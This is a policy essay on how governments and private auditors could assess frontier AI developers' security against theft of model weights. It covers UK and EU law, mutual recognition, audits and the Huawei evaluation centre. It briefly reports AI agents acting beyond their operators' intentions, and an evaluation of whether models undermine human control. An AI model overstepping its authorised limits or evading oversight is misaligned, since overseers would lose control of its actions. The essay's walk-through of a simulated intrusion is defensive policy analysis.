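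In October 2026, ministers proposed an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of essential services and their suppliers. Elle Smith, a critic of the amendment, warns that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and penalise those that refused (Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). A developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives a milder account, in which the amendment would help officials learn how AI-related incidents happen and prevent more of them. Both accounts may be right, because the powers could be broadly worded but used modestly at first. Ministers would still have to consult industry and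 write secondary legislation, which will probably determine how far inspections go.

A cyber law suits security assessments better than a law on model testing, because cyber regulators already examine organisations' own networks. But the bill mainly addresses disruption to essential services, and a spy can copy model weights without disrupting any service. Unless the regulations mention theft of weights, inspectors might check that a developer could keep its service running without checking who could steal the model. The government would also limit the sharing of information abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Google might be content for the United States to see British findings about its network, but less content for France to see them.

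### A simulated attack that begins in London

Suppose the NCSC, with Google's agreement, simulates an attack on Google DeepMind's London office to learn whether a foreign intelligence service could use the office to reach the model weights. Suppose too that the weights are in an American data centre, which Google has not confirmed. The team starts in the street and follows any route it finds.

| Step | Who must give permission | Where the team must stop |
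|---|---|---|
| A tester follows employees through the door and hides a small device on the office network | The company that occupies the office, and the landlord for any shared entrance; the police need a warning | Other tenants' floors, and employees' homes |
| The team tricks an employee into revealing a password and takes over a work laptop | The company that owns the laptop and controls access to it | Personal phones and private accounts |
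| The password also works on Google's worldwide login system, which runs partly on servers abroad | Google LLC in California, and prudently the US government, since the testers are British officials | At the login page, unless the team already has these permissions in writing |
| The login opens servers that also hold customers' messages and files | Google for the servers; Google cannot simply consent on its customers' behalf to strangers reading their files | Before opening anything that belongs to a customer |
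| The team finds a path to the model weights | Google LLC and the US government | At a dummy file that Google has placed beside the weights |

The test becomes legally harder when the team reaches the worldwide login system, because a London manager can let testers into the office but probably cannot authorise access to servers that another Google company runs. Permission from Google LLC would solve most of the problem under American computer crime law, which, like Britain's, depends on whether the access was authorised.

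Whether British officials working remotely from London would also need the American government's consent is less clear. In 2018 Britain's attorney general argued that international law has no specific rule against entering computers just because they are in another state. On that view, Google's permission might be enough. France took a stricter position in 2019, saying that unauthorised entry into French systems could breach its sovereignty. Britain would still be wise to ask Washington first, because American defenders who noticed a British intelligence agency inside Google's network might respond before learning that it was an exercise.

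Stopping in the right place is also technically difficult, because cloud services move data between countries automatically and testers may not know where a server is. A written rule would not be enough, so Google would have to give the team a list of permitted network addresses and block the rest. This is especially important if the testers use AI agents to search for weaknesses. In September 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that agents had acted beyond their operators' intentions in incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). If an agent run from a laptop in London got into a customer's files, an authorised test could become a crime and cause a diplomatic dispute.

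If Google or Washington refused permission for the later steps, the British team would have to stop at the login page. It would still know that an intruder could enter the office, steal a password and reach the worldwide network's login page with it. That would be enough to order repairs in London, but the team would not know whether an intruder could go on to copy the weights. A good result in London also would not show that other offices connected to the same servers are secure.

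### The EU's claim through its market

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including those with no laboratory in a member state. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have duties under the Act because they have European customers. It also requires the makers of the most powerful models, which it calls "models with systemic risk", to protect them and the physical infrastructure they run on with adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this class. Britain has no such direct legal duty concerning a developer's own defences.

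Article 91 lets the Commission require a company to supply documents and other information it needs to check compliance. The company can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the documents leave doubts about compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for Alphabet could exceed $10 billion. Companies that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

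Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 of the EU's AI Act mentions simulated attacks or gives officials a right to enter a developer's premises. The EU's Digital Services Act expressly lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large online platforms. The Commission could use Article 91 to demand a record of who has access to the model weights, or the results of a company's last penetration test. It might argue that it needs to examine the servers to check, under Article 92, whether a developer is meeting its cybersecurity duty. A developer could reply that Article 92 covers evaluating a model, not attacking a network, and the wording partly supports that reply.

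RUSI contrasts these published powers with the American scheme, in which officials use a classified threshold to choose models. Companies can read the EU's rules and challenge a decision in court. RUSI also finds developers reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. AISI would report a weakness privately, but the Commission could use it as evidence for a fine, so a sensible company lawyer would advise engineers to answer only what the Commission asked.

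The Commission expects most large developers to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, each signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand, including outside criminals and malicious insiders, and must put matching defences in place. It should encrypt unreleased weights, keep a register of the devices and places that hold them, and restrict digital and physical access to them. It should also test its defences, using outside reviewers where its own staff lack the expertise. If someone steals the weights, the developer must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of the theft.

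The weak point is the Code's security goal. The Code refers to "other expected threat actors" but does not require every company to plan for a state-level attacker, so a developer can set a lower goal if it can justify that choice. An AI Office official reviewing its file could then find the company fully compliant even though a foreign intelligence service could still steal from it.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes the commitments on weights. Meta refused to sign but is still bound by the Act's cybersecurity duty and has to show compliance by other means. In early December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and no public record appears to show it using Article 91 or 92 to examine a developer's own defences.

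### Why Mistral answers to both Brussels and Paris

France is Mistral's home country, but the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, partly so that 27 national authorities do not reach different conclusions. French officials therefore cannot exempt Mistral from those rules, and the Commission can ask Mistral the same questions it asks Google. The cybersecurity duty applies to Mistral only for models classed as posing systemic risk. Once Mistral has published a model's weights, the Code's commitments on protecting them no longer apply to that model.

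The EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act does not change that. If French intelligence learned that a foreign service was trying to recruit Mistral's engineers, France would be responsible for the response and for any simulated attack based on secret knowledge of that service's methods. The treaties also let a member state withhold information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests, and France could keep ANSSI's findings from the Commission on that ground.

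Mistral itself would still have to answer the Commission's lawful requests about its defences. The Commission could learn that Mistral encrypts its weights and who has access to them, but only the French government would know whether those measures had withstood a realistic attack. The two might then disagree about whether Mistral's security was adequate, and the Commission would lack the better evidence.

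### How much a host can see, and for how long

A host's limited view would be a serious gap if Britain were Google DeepMind's only assessor. It matters less if Britain is checking whether spies could get into the company through its London office. Spies look for the weakest entrance, and the host is best placed to check one on its own territory.

Britain's research programme might eventually narrow the gap through attestation, in which hardware produces evidence that a computer is running an approved configuration. A British assessor could check this evidence from a server in Oregon without travelling there. But attestation would not reveal that a guard had taken a bribe or that an engineer had lent a pass to a friend, and the assessor would have to trust whoever made the hardware.

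Access can also end. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. If ministers press developers too hard, the developers may offer less. They can withhold a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, or make a foreign agency wait, as the EU's agency ENISA has found. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. Smith attributes this to regulatory friction, but Britain had no frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial choices probably explain much of its figure.

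Losing access is a real threat because Britain now uses foreign models to defend its own systems. The Cabinet Office says two pilots using frontier AI have helped to find and fix more than 1,000 possible vulnerabilities in government systems. An official who wanted to fail a developer on security would know that the developer might be supplying those tools.

Britain has more bargaining power over Google than a country where Google only has customers does. Google could delay a product launch in Britain at modest cost, but moving its London researchers would take years and many would refuse to go. A statutory duty attached to the premises would therefore be hard to escape, while one attached to sales would tempt a company to leave the market. Even so, a British law could not compel the American government to let Google share everything. In June 2026, an export order that applied only to foreign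 nationals led Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models for every customer, to be sure of complying.

### Britain's notice to Apple

Developers have a further reason to be wary of Britain as an assessor. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government issue secret orders, called technical capability notices, that require communications companies to maintain the ability to give it access to data. A company that receives a notice may not reveal the notice's existence without permission.

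In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had served such a notice on Apple. It reportedly demanded access to backups encrypted so that Apple itself could not read them, including those of users outside Britain. Apple withdrew that encryption from British customers and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The tribunal refused the government's request to keep the basic facts of the case secret. In August the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the press reported a second notice, limited to British users' data.

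The government that issued the notice would also receive the results of a security assessment. A report on Google's network would show officials which systems hold which data and where a hidden means of access would be easiest to add. A developer could reasonably fear that an assessment intended to close weaknesses would help others in government exploit them. The notice itself concerned customers' data, and nobody has suggested that Britain used it to learn about Apple's defences or to copy an AI model.

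This objection favours the United States less than it may seem to. American agencies can also use secret orders to make companies hand over data, and Google is already subject to those orders. If a developer rejected every government that can issue such orders, no capable government would be left to assess it. Britain has its powers whether or not it assesses a developer, although an assessment would make them easier to use.

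Britain could reduce the danger by giving the work to AISI or an approved private company, with only a few NCSC specialists involved. It could also require assessors to report every flaw to the developer immediately. GCHQ's published policy favours disclosing the software flaws it finds, but lets the agency keep some of them secret for intelligence purposes. Parliament could remove that exception for flaws found during an assessment and bar other parts of government from using the findings. A promise in a memorandum would not be enough, because it could not stop the Home Office from issuing a notice.

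## The case for shared or private assessment

Neither the American nor the British government can easily see everything relevant to security at Google DeepMind, and the company has reasons to be wary of both. Governments could avoid leaving the assessment to one national agency by testing developers together or by accepting each other's results, which is known as mutual recognition. Alternatively, developers could hire private assessors, and governments could rely on the assessors' findings.

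Mutual recognition could also make assessment safer, because fewer teams would learn a working way to reach the model weights. If three governments recognised each other's tests, only one team would know the method, and the other two governments would receive only its conclusion.

### Common Criteria certificates

Governments have accepted each other's security checks on computer products for more than twenty years. Under a standard called Common Criteria, the manufacturer of a network switch or a smart card writes down what the product protects and which attacks it should resist. A licensed laboratory then tests the product against those claims. A national authority, such as Germany's cybersecurity agency BSI, reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The other members of the recognition arrangement accept the certificate without testing the product again.

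Jordan and Belgium joined the arrangement in December 2024, bringing it to 33 members, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. Both joined as "certificate consuming" participants, which accept other countries' certificates but issue none. A similar category would suit the many countries that use foreign AI models but have no agency able to test the companies that make them.

The standard has seven levels of testing, and BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* explains that members accept each other's certificates only up to level 2, apart from those based on requirements that members wrote together. At level 2, a laboratory looks for weaknesses that an attacker with basic skills could exploit. The limit was level 4 until 2014, when members lowered it, partly because they wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce.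 A smaller group of European states recognised certificates at much higher levels for smart cards and similar devices, where a few agencies knew each other's laboratories well.

The arrangement also has a national-security exception, which lets a member refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with the member's own law, particularly when the product will protect classified information. States therefore rely on each other's tests for ordinary purposes but keep the right to do their own in these sensitive cases. They would probably want the same exception for an AI developer whose weights a foreign intelligence service was trying to steal.

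A Common Criteria certificate also covers only one version of one product. It could help assess the hardware that protects the weights, but not a whole company, because a developer's staff, buildings and network keep changing.

### Simulated attacks on European banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, comes closer to what an AI developer would need, because it requires simulated attacks on whole organisations. Important banks and other financial firms must normally undergo one at least every three years. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), follow a method that European central banks had already developed. A test runs as follows:

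1. The authority of the member state that supervises the bank normally leads. If the bank runs important functions in other member states, their authorities can observe or assign a test manager of their own.
2. A small "control team" inside the bank chooses which functions to test and hires the testers. The lead authority has to approve its main decisions. Almost nobody else at the bank knows about the test.
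3. An outside intelligence firm spends about four weeks working out who might attack the bank and how.
4. The testers attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. If they get stuck, the control team may give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, with the authority's agreement.
5. The attackers and the bank's defenders replay the attack together, and the bank plans its repairs.
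6. The authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, so that other authorities can recognise it.

The attestation confirms that a proper test took place. It is separate from the findings and the repair plan, so a supervisor elsewhere in the EU can rely on the test without receiving details that could help someone break into the bank. An equivalent for AI would let the US government tell the British government that it had tested Google's network to an agreed standard. But an attestation does not mean that the bank passed, and the British government would also want to know whether Google had fixed what the testers found.

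Two other features would help with AI developers. Companies in the same group that share computer systems can undergo a joint test, which would suit Google DeepMind, since it depends on Google. The Commission also strongly encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank during the test. A similar separation at the EU's AI Office would ease the worry that engineers who speak openly to it are giving evidence to a regulator that can impose fines.

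The bank system depends on all EU members applying the same law, answering to the same court and already supervising banks together. These conditions do not exist between Britain and the United States. The system's testers and intelligence providers are also usually commercial firms, and 12 weeks gives them little time to imitate an attack by a state.

### Vouching for a site

Governments trust each other more when they protect military secrets. When an American defence contractor wants to send classified drawings to a factory in England, the American government asks the British government whether the factory has a facility clearance. If it does not, British officials examine its owners, locks, alarms and computers, and vet the managers and staff who will handle the drawings. Britain then gives the United States a written assurance, and the drawings travel through official channels. British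 officials continue to inspect the factory and report any loss. American officials rely on the assurance instead of inspecting the factory themselves, and the same process works in the other direction. The two countries have had a general agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 1961.

This approach fits the London office of an American AI developer well. Britain would examine a site on its own territory without foreign officials visiting, and the United States would learn whether the office was secure enough to connect to servers that held the model weights. The approach could also work for vetting staff. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, points out that US arms-export rules already accept a host government's clearance of foreign employees as one way to qualify them for access to controlled technical data.

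The existing agreements would not cover model weights, because they protect governments' classified information and the weights belong to companies. Britain and the United States would have to agree on a new category or classify the weights, and classifying them would make it much harder for a company to use them in a commercial product. A clearance also mainly shows that a site follows the rules. A factory can have approved locks and vetted staff and still have a login system that a skilled team could break into in a week.

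### What British and American AI testers already share

In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed that their new AI institutes would test models together and exchange staff. Later that year the institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In 2025 they worked with both companies on safeguards against misuse. According to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards. In 2026 the British and American bodies jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

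All of this was model testing. It shows that the two governments can plan tests together, but it is little evidence of whether either would accept the other's assessment of a company's network. The Kimi evaluation illustrates the difference between testing a model and assessing a network, because British and American officials could study the Chinese model but could not inspect Moonshot's offices without China's consent.

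The wider network of institutes is further from doing security assessments. Governments agreed to create it at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November, with members including Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan and Kenya. According to DataGuidance, its first joint exercise, led by the United States, Britain and Singapore, examined how models perform in several languages. Small differences in method and in how members ran the model could change the results. Comparable results would be even harder to produce for teams that test a company's security by attacking its offices and network.

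Members also had unequal abilities. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) found that only Britain had by then published significant work on concrete evaluations. It attributed the popularity of model testing to the shared language that testing gives officials in different countries. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the American think tank IAPS asked whether the network should have tiers and include China. Both questions would become more urgent if members exchanged information about developers' weaknesses.

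Secrecy is another obstacle. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) lists classified material among the subjects discussed at a 2024 workshop held by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. An evaluation that requires security clearance may be possible only in the developer's own jurisdiction, because that government can most easily clear the company's staff and tell them what it knows. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) suggests that institutes could require selected employees of developers to obtain clearance and discuss the most sensitive findings only with them. That would work for an American institute and an American company, but a British institute assessing the same company would need the United States to accept British clearances, or American employees with clearances that Britain accepts.

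### Would one state accept another's assessment?

Mutual recognition needs a common standard, and none yet exists for simulating an intelligence service's attack on an AI developer. RAND's five security levels come closest, but they describe the strength of defences without specifying how an assessor should measure it. Two competent teams could therefore give the same company different grades if they tried different routes, stopped at different points, or one was luckier.

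Each government would also have to trust the other's agency to report bad news. The American testing body, CAISI (now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), has become harder to trust to do so. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff were reporting informally to an office of the White House, although they belonged to an independent division of the Commerce Department. This does not prove that anyone has changed a result, and the centre's work so far concerns models. But a British minister who received its favourable verdict on Google's defences would have to wonder whether the White House would have allowed an unfavourable one.

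An international body could reduce this dependence on one government. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty covering developers that train models with more than a set amount of computing. A network of institutes would oversee audits of these developers' models, information security and governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. However, governments would have to let foreign officials take part in decisions about their most valuable companies.

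*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) considers on-site evaluation the best way to protect sensitive material during testing. But it notes that states may see foreign evaluators as a threat to their sovereignty and an espionage risk, and that AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), states must consent to the individual IAEA inspectors who visit them, in part to protect industrial secrets. Britain and the United States could partly address the concerns about foreign evaluators by likewise agreeing on named people for each assessment. Each government could then reject suspected spies, but it could also reject assessors because they were highly skilled.

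### What a private audit would promise

Private assessors can avoid some of these problems, because an American company can hire a British firm without either government sending officials abroad. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of frontier developers examine four areas, including information security. The auditor would check whether the company's claims were true and whether its practices matched its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The proposal grades audits on four levels of assurance.

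| Assurance level | What the auditor does | What this would mean for information security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and looks mainly at particular systems | The auditor could check a claim about one system but say little about the whole network |
| 2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the whole organisation | The auditor could compare the stated rules on access to weights with the records of who used them |
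| 3 | Takes fewer of the company's claims for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems and processes | The auditor could look for copies of the weights that the company had not mentioned |
| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | The auditor could be confident that the company had not hidden a serious weakness |

The right-hand column applies the general descriptions to security. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Levels 3 and 4 still need research.

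An assurance level measures how confident an auditor can be, while a RAND level describes which attackers the defences would stop. An audit at assurance level 4 could establish beyond serious doubt that a company's defences would stop only amateurs. A company might also have excellent defences that a level 1 audit could not confirm.

The proposal also calls for findings to list the assumptions behind them and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. In a security assessment, a new data centre or supplier might be enough to cancel part of a report. This would give other governments better information than a yearly certificate, but only if someone told them when a finding had lapsed.

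### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six American companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the work. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

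In early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The controls they will check mainly concern what models can do and whether the models behave as intended, including whether a model breaks into computer systems. A company could satisfy the accord without asking its auditor whether a foreign spy could copy its model weights.

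The accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an auditor could help design a company's controls and then be asked to judge them, or could accept a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. The warning is sound, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may audit. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality, and a foreign government would struggle to tell the audits apart.

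Anthropic and OpenAI have already named outside evaluators:

| Developer | Evaluator | Announced work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, an American nonprofit | Employee-like access; METR will publish its risk assessments |
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Tests of models, their alignment and their safeguards |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Evaluation |
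| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models try to undermine human control |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing the company's own alignment evaluations |
| OpenAI | METR and Goodfire | Part of the same pilot on alignment, safeguards and monitoring |

Alignment here means whether a model pursues the goals people intended. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The details of the OpenAI work come from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

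The announced evaluations focus on models, although evaluators who work inside a company may notice careless security. Developers may also have hired other firms to test their networks by attacking them, since companies often do this without announcing it. Giving evaluators deep access creates a security risk, because a spy who could not get a job at Anthropic might try to get one at METR.

Access has already caused disputes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and thought the pilot might satisfy the accord, but not Altman's earlier pledge. Apollo Research won the right to explain publicly the conditions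 and limits of its work. A security assessor should ask for the same right, because failing to find a route to the weights means little if the company barred the assessor from testing the most promising routes.

Payment is a second weakness, because an assessor that depends on a client's money has a reason to soften a bad report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, but it has personal ties to them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that a lead investigator of an incident at OpenAI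 is married to someone who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says the appointment came after the investigation ended.

### Private firms have nationalities too

A private assessor has a home country even though it does not act for a government, and its staff may have worked for that country's intelligence agencies. Curi mentions Booz Allen, an American defence contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients. The company has long supplied staff to American intelligence agencies, and Edward Snowden was working for it at an NSA site in 2013 when he took the documents he later leaked. If Booz Allen assessed Mistral, French officials would have good reason to ask who else might learn what it found.

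Accenture is harder to assign to one country. It is legally Irish, but it does much of its business in the United States and has an American subsidiary that works for defence and intelligence agencies. Faculty, which leads the work at Anthropic, began as an independent London company and has worked for AISI and defence clients. Neither the British nor the American government appears to have objected to Anthropic choosing a firm with British roots to examine its models, though both might take more interest if Faculty were mapping Anthropic's network.

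The third example is Irregular, a company with Israeli founders that tests models' hacking abilities for OpenAI and others. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, helped write RAND's study of model weights, so the firm understands the problem well. Israeli security companies often recruit veterans of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. The same experience that makes these veterans useful in a simulated attack might worry a client. A developer could ask about testers' past service, but it could not easily check the answers.

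Contracts offer some protection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators could promise to warn the developer if anyone demanded its information, unless the law prevented them. Secret government orders often do forbid such warnings. A developer could limit the damage by keeping all the evidence on its own premises, but evaluators would still remember what they had seen.

### What private testers do not know

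Private firms can be very good at breaking into networks, and they see many real attacks while helping clients recover. But they usually lack a government's classified knowledge of attackers, so their simulations of state attacks are based largely on methods that victims have already discovered.

The Pentagon's certification scheme for suppliers deals with this gap by dividing the work. Accredited private firms assess many of the companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information, and the Defense Department examines the ownership of those firms for foreign influence. The department's own assessors check the companies that need the highest level of certification, which is meant to protect against state hackers. A similar division would suit AI developers, with private firms checking for routine weaknesses and a government agency running the hardest tests.

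Governments can also brief private testers. Britain's NCSC approves private companies to test government systems, using staff who hold security clearances. It could tell a few cleared testers how a particular intelligence service works and let them use that knowledge to test an AI developer's London office. But the testers would owe Britain a duty of secrecy, so the developer might not learn why they chose a particular route of attack. If the information came from the United States, Britain would also need American permission to share it, and the private assessor would depend on both governments.

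## What happened when governments inspected foreign technology companies

From 2010, Britain used vetted engineers to examine the equipment that the Chinese company Huawei sold to British phone networks. Russia demanded to read the source code of Western software before approving it for sale. Both governments were inspecting products, whereas a security assessment of an AI developer would check how well the company protects its own secrets.

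### Who ran the Huawei centre

Huawei became an important supplier in Britain after winning work on BT's network upgrade in 2004. British officials feared that China might exploit flaws in Huawei's equipment, and in 2010 the company agreed to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned, ran and paid for the centre, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*, but the centre's main obligation was to meet GCHQ's requirements.

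GCHQ sponsored the staff's security clearances. Recruits had to be British nationals and pass Developed Vetting, the check that members of the intelligence services undergo. They worked under escort until their clearance came through, which typically took six months. The centre's managing director until 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ. A GCHQ official chaired the panel that chose his successor, a former Microsoft executive, and Huawei's headquarters ratified the choice.

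In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee recommended that GCHQ, rather than Huawei, employ the inspectors. The National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, disagreed in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). As Huawei employees, the inspectors could see its equipment and code and talk to its engineers. Confidentiality agreements between Huawei and hundreds of its suppliers would have hindered outsiders. Darroch also thought taxpayers might become liable for commercial losses if GCHQ came between Huawei and its customers. He recommended an oversight board instead.

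The board began work in 2014 with a GCHQ official, Ciaran Martin, as chair and a Huawei executive as his deputy. Civil servants and executives from BT and Vodafone also sat on it. The members tried to agree, but GCHQ had the final say. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and found mostly minor problems. In the first audit, for example, they found that Huawei UK had set the inspectors' bonuses without letting the centre's managers review them.

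### What the inspectors found

The centre carried out two main kinds of inspection. In a product evaluation, staff examined one product by itself. In a solution evaluation, they tested products in a copy of a phone company's network.

| Year of work | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations | Oversight board's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 | 4 | Risks to national security sufficiently mitigated |
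| 2015 | 10 | 4 | The same |
| 2017 | 27 | 3 | Only limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | 3 | Only limited assurance; no material progress by Huawei |
| 2019 | 42 | 4 | Only limited assurance; limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | 5 | No overall improvement in software quality |

The 2015 figures come from the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2016*. The board reached the same favourable conclusion a year later in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017).

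The verdict changed in the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*. The NCSC, which had taken over GCHQ's part in the arrangement, had found that several Huawei products depended on another company's operating system. Normal support for that system would end in 2020, years before Huawei planned to retire some of the products. The inspectors also could not consistently rebuild Huawei's software from its source code.

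The *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* was harsher, describing "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. The inspectors had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to phone companies in a year. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A later release had only six full copies but still contained code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. In places, programmers had given an unsafe function the name of a safe one, which made the code look safer than it was.

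The NCSC believed that poor engineering, not the Chinese state, had caused these defects, though a careless mistake can be as useful to an attacker as a deliberate one. When the inspectors found more flaws in 2019, the NCSC attributed the increase to better inspection and some badly written components. The number of known flaws was therefore a poor measure of whether the equipment was becoming more dangerous.

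Huawei repaired many of the faults, sometimes slowly. It had rejected a critical report from the centre in 2016, and the inspectors later found the same problems across its product lines. According to the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020. By the end of that year, only a quarter of the circuit boards with the outdated operating system still needed attention.

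### Matching the code to the equipment

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and tools convert it into the binary that a machine runs. An inspector who reads the source code learns about the machine only if its binary came from that code. The inspectors therefore tried to rebuild Huawei's products from source and compare the results with the software the company released, a check they called binary equivalence.

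The centre first tried this in 2011 but failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code. Huawei had sent the complete code by the end of 2017, but its build process was also unreliable. Some tools gave different results from the same input, and files left over from earlier builds cluttered the computers. By the 2018 report, engineers could reliably rebuild only one of four trial products, and no British phone company was later able to install that version.

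The *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* finally recorded matches for eight product builds. Huawei promised to extend this to all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. Until then, the inspectors had found real flaws but could not prove, for most products, that they had examined the code in use. The evidence therefore did not fully support the board's judgment, in three earlier years, that the risks were sufficiently mitigated.

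A match for one version did not show that other versions matched. In 2019 the four British mobile operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them, and the centre had to analyse each one. A match also did not show whether the code was secure.

### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

Ministers knew about these defects in January 2020 and still allowed Huawei a limited role in 5G. They classed it as a high-risk supplier, excluded it from the network core and sensitive sites, and capped its share of the remaining equipment at 35 percent. They also relied on the centre's inspections as a safeguard.

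American sanctions added to the British inspectors' work. In May 2019 the United States, citing alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran, put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts the supply of American technology to the organisations it names. In May 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American technology. Huawei would need different chips, and the inspectors would have to examine the redesigned products. They had already begun to analyse some modified products in late 2019, and expected the extra work to limit how many products they could check.

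The NCSC concluded that neither it nor the centre could give enough assurance about some products under the new American rules. On 14 July 2020 the digital secretary, Oliver Dowden, announced that phone companies could not buy Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and must remove what they had by the end of 2027. He estimated that the restrictions would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

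The sanctions appear to have mattered more than the centre's findings. Ministers already knew about the engineering problems in January, when they allowed Huawei to stay, and the main new technical consideration in July was the American rule. The oversight board had no part in the decision. The government also allowed phone companies to keep Huawei's 2G, 3G and 4G equipment, although some of the worst published defects were in a 4G base station.

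The findings probably still made the outcome more likely. The NCSC had warned for two years that new Huawei products would be hard to manage because it could not rely on the company's engineering. The government might have given a supplier with a better record time to show that its replacement chips were safe. Political pressure also contributed. In March, 38 Conservative MPs had voted against their own government to demand Huawei's complete removal, and the Trump administration was pressing for a ban, so ministers may have welcomed a technical reason to change course.

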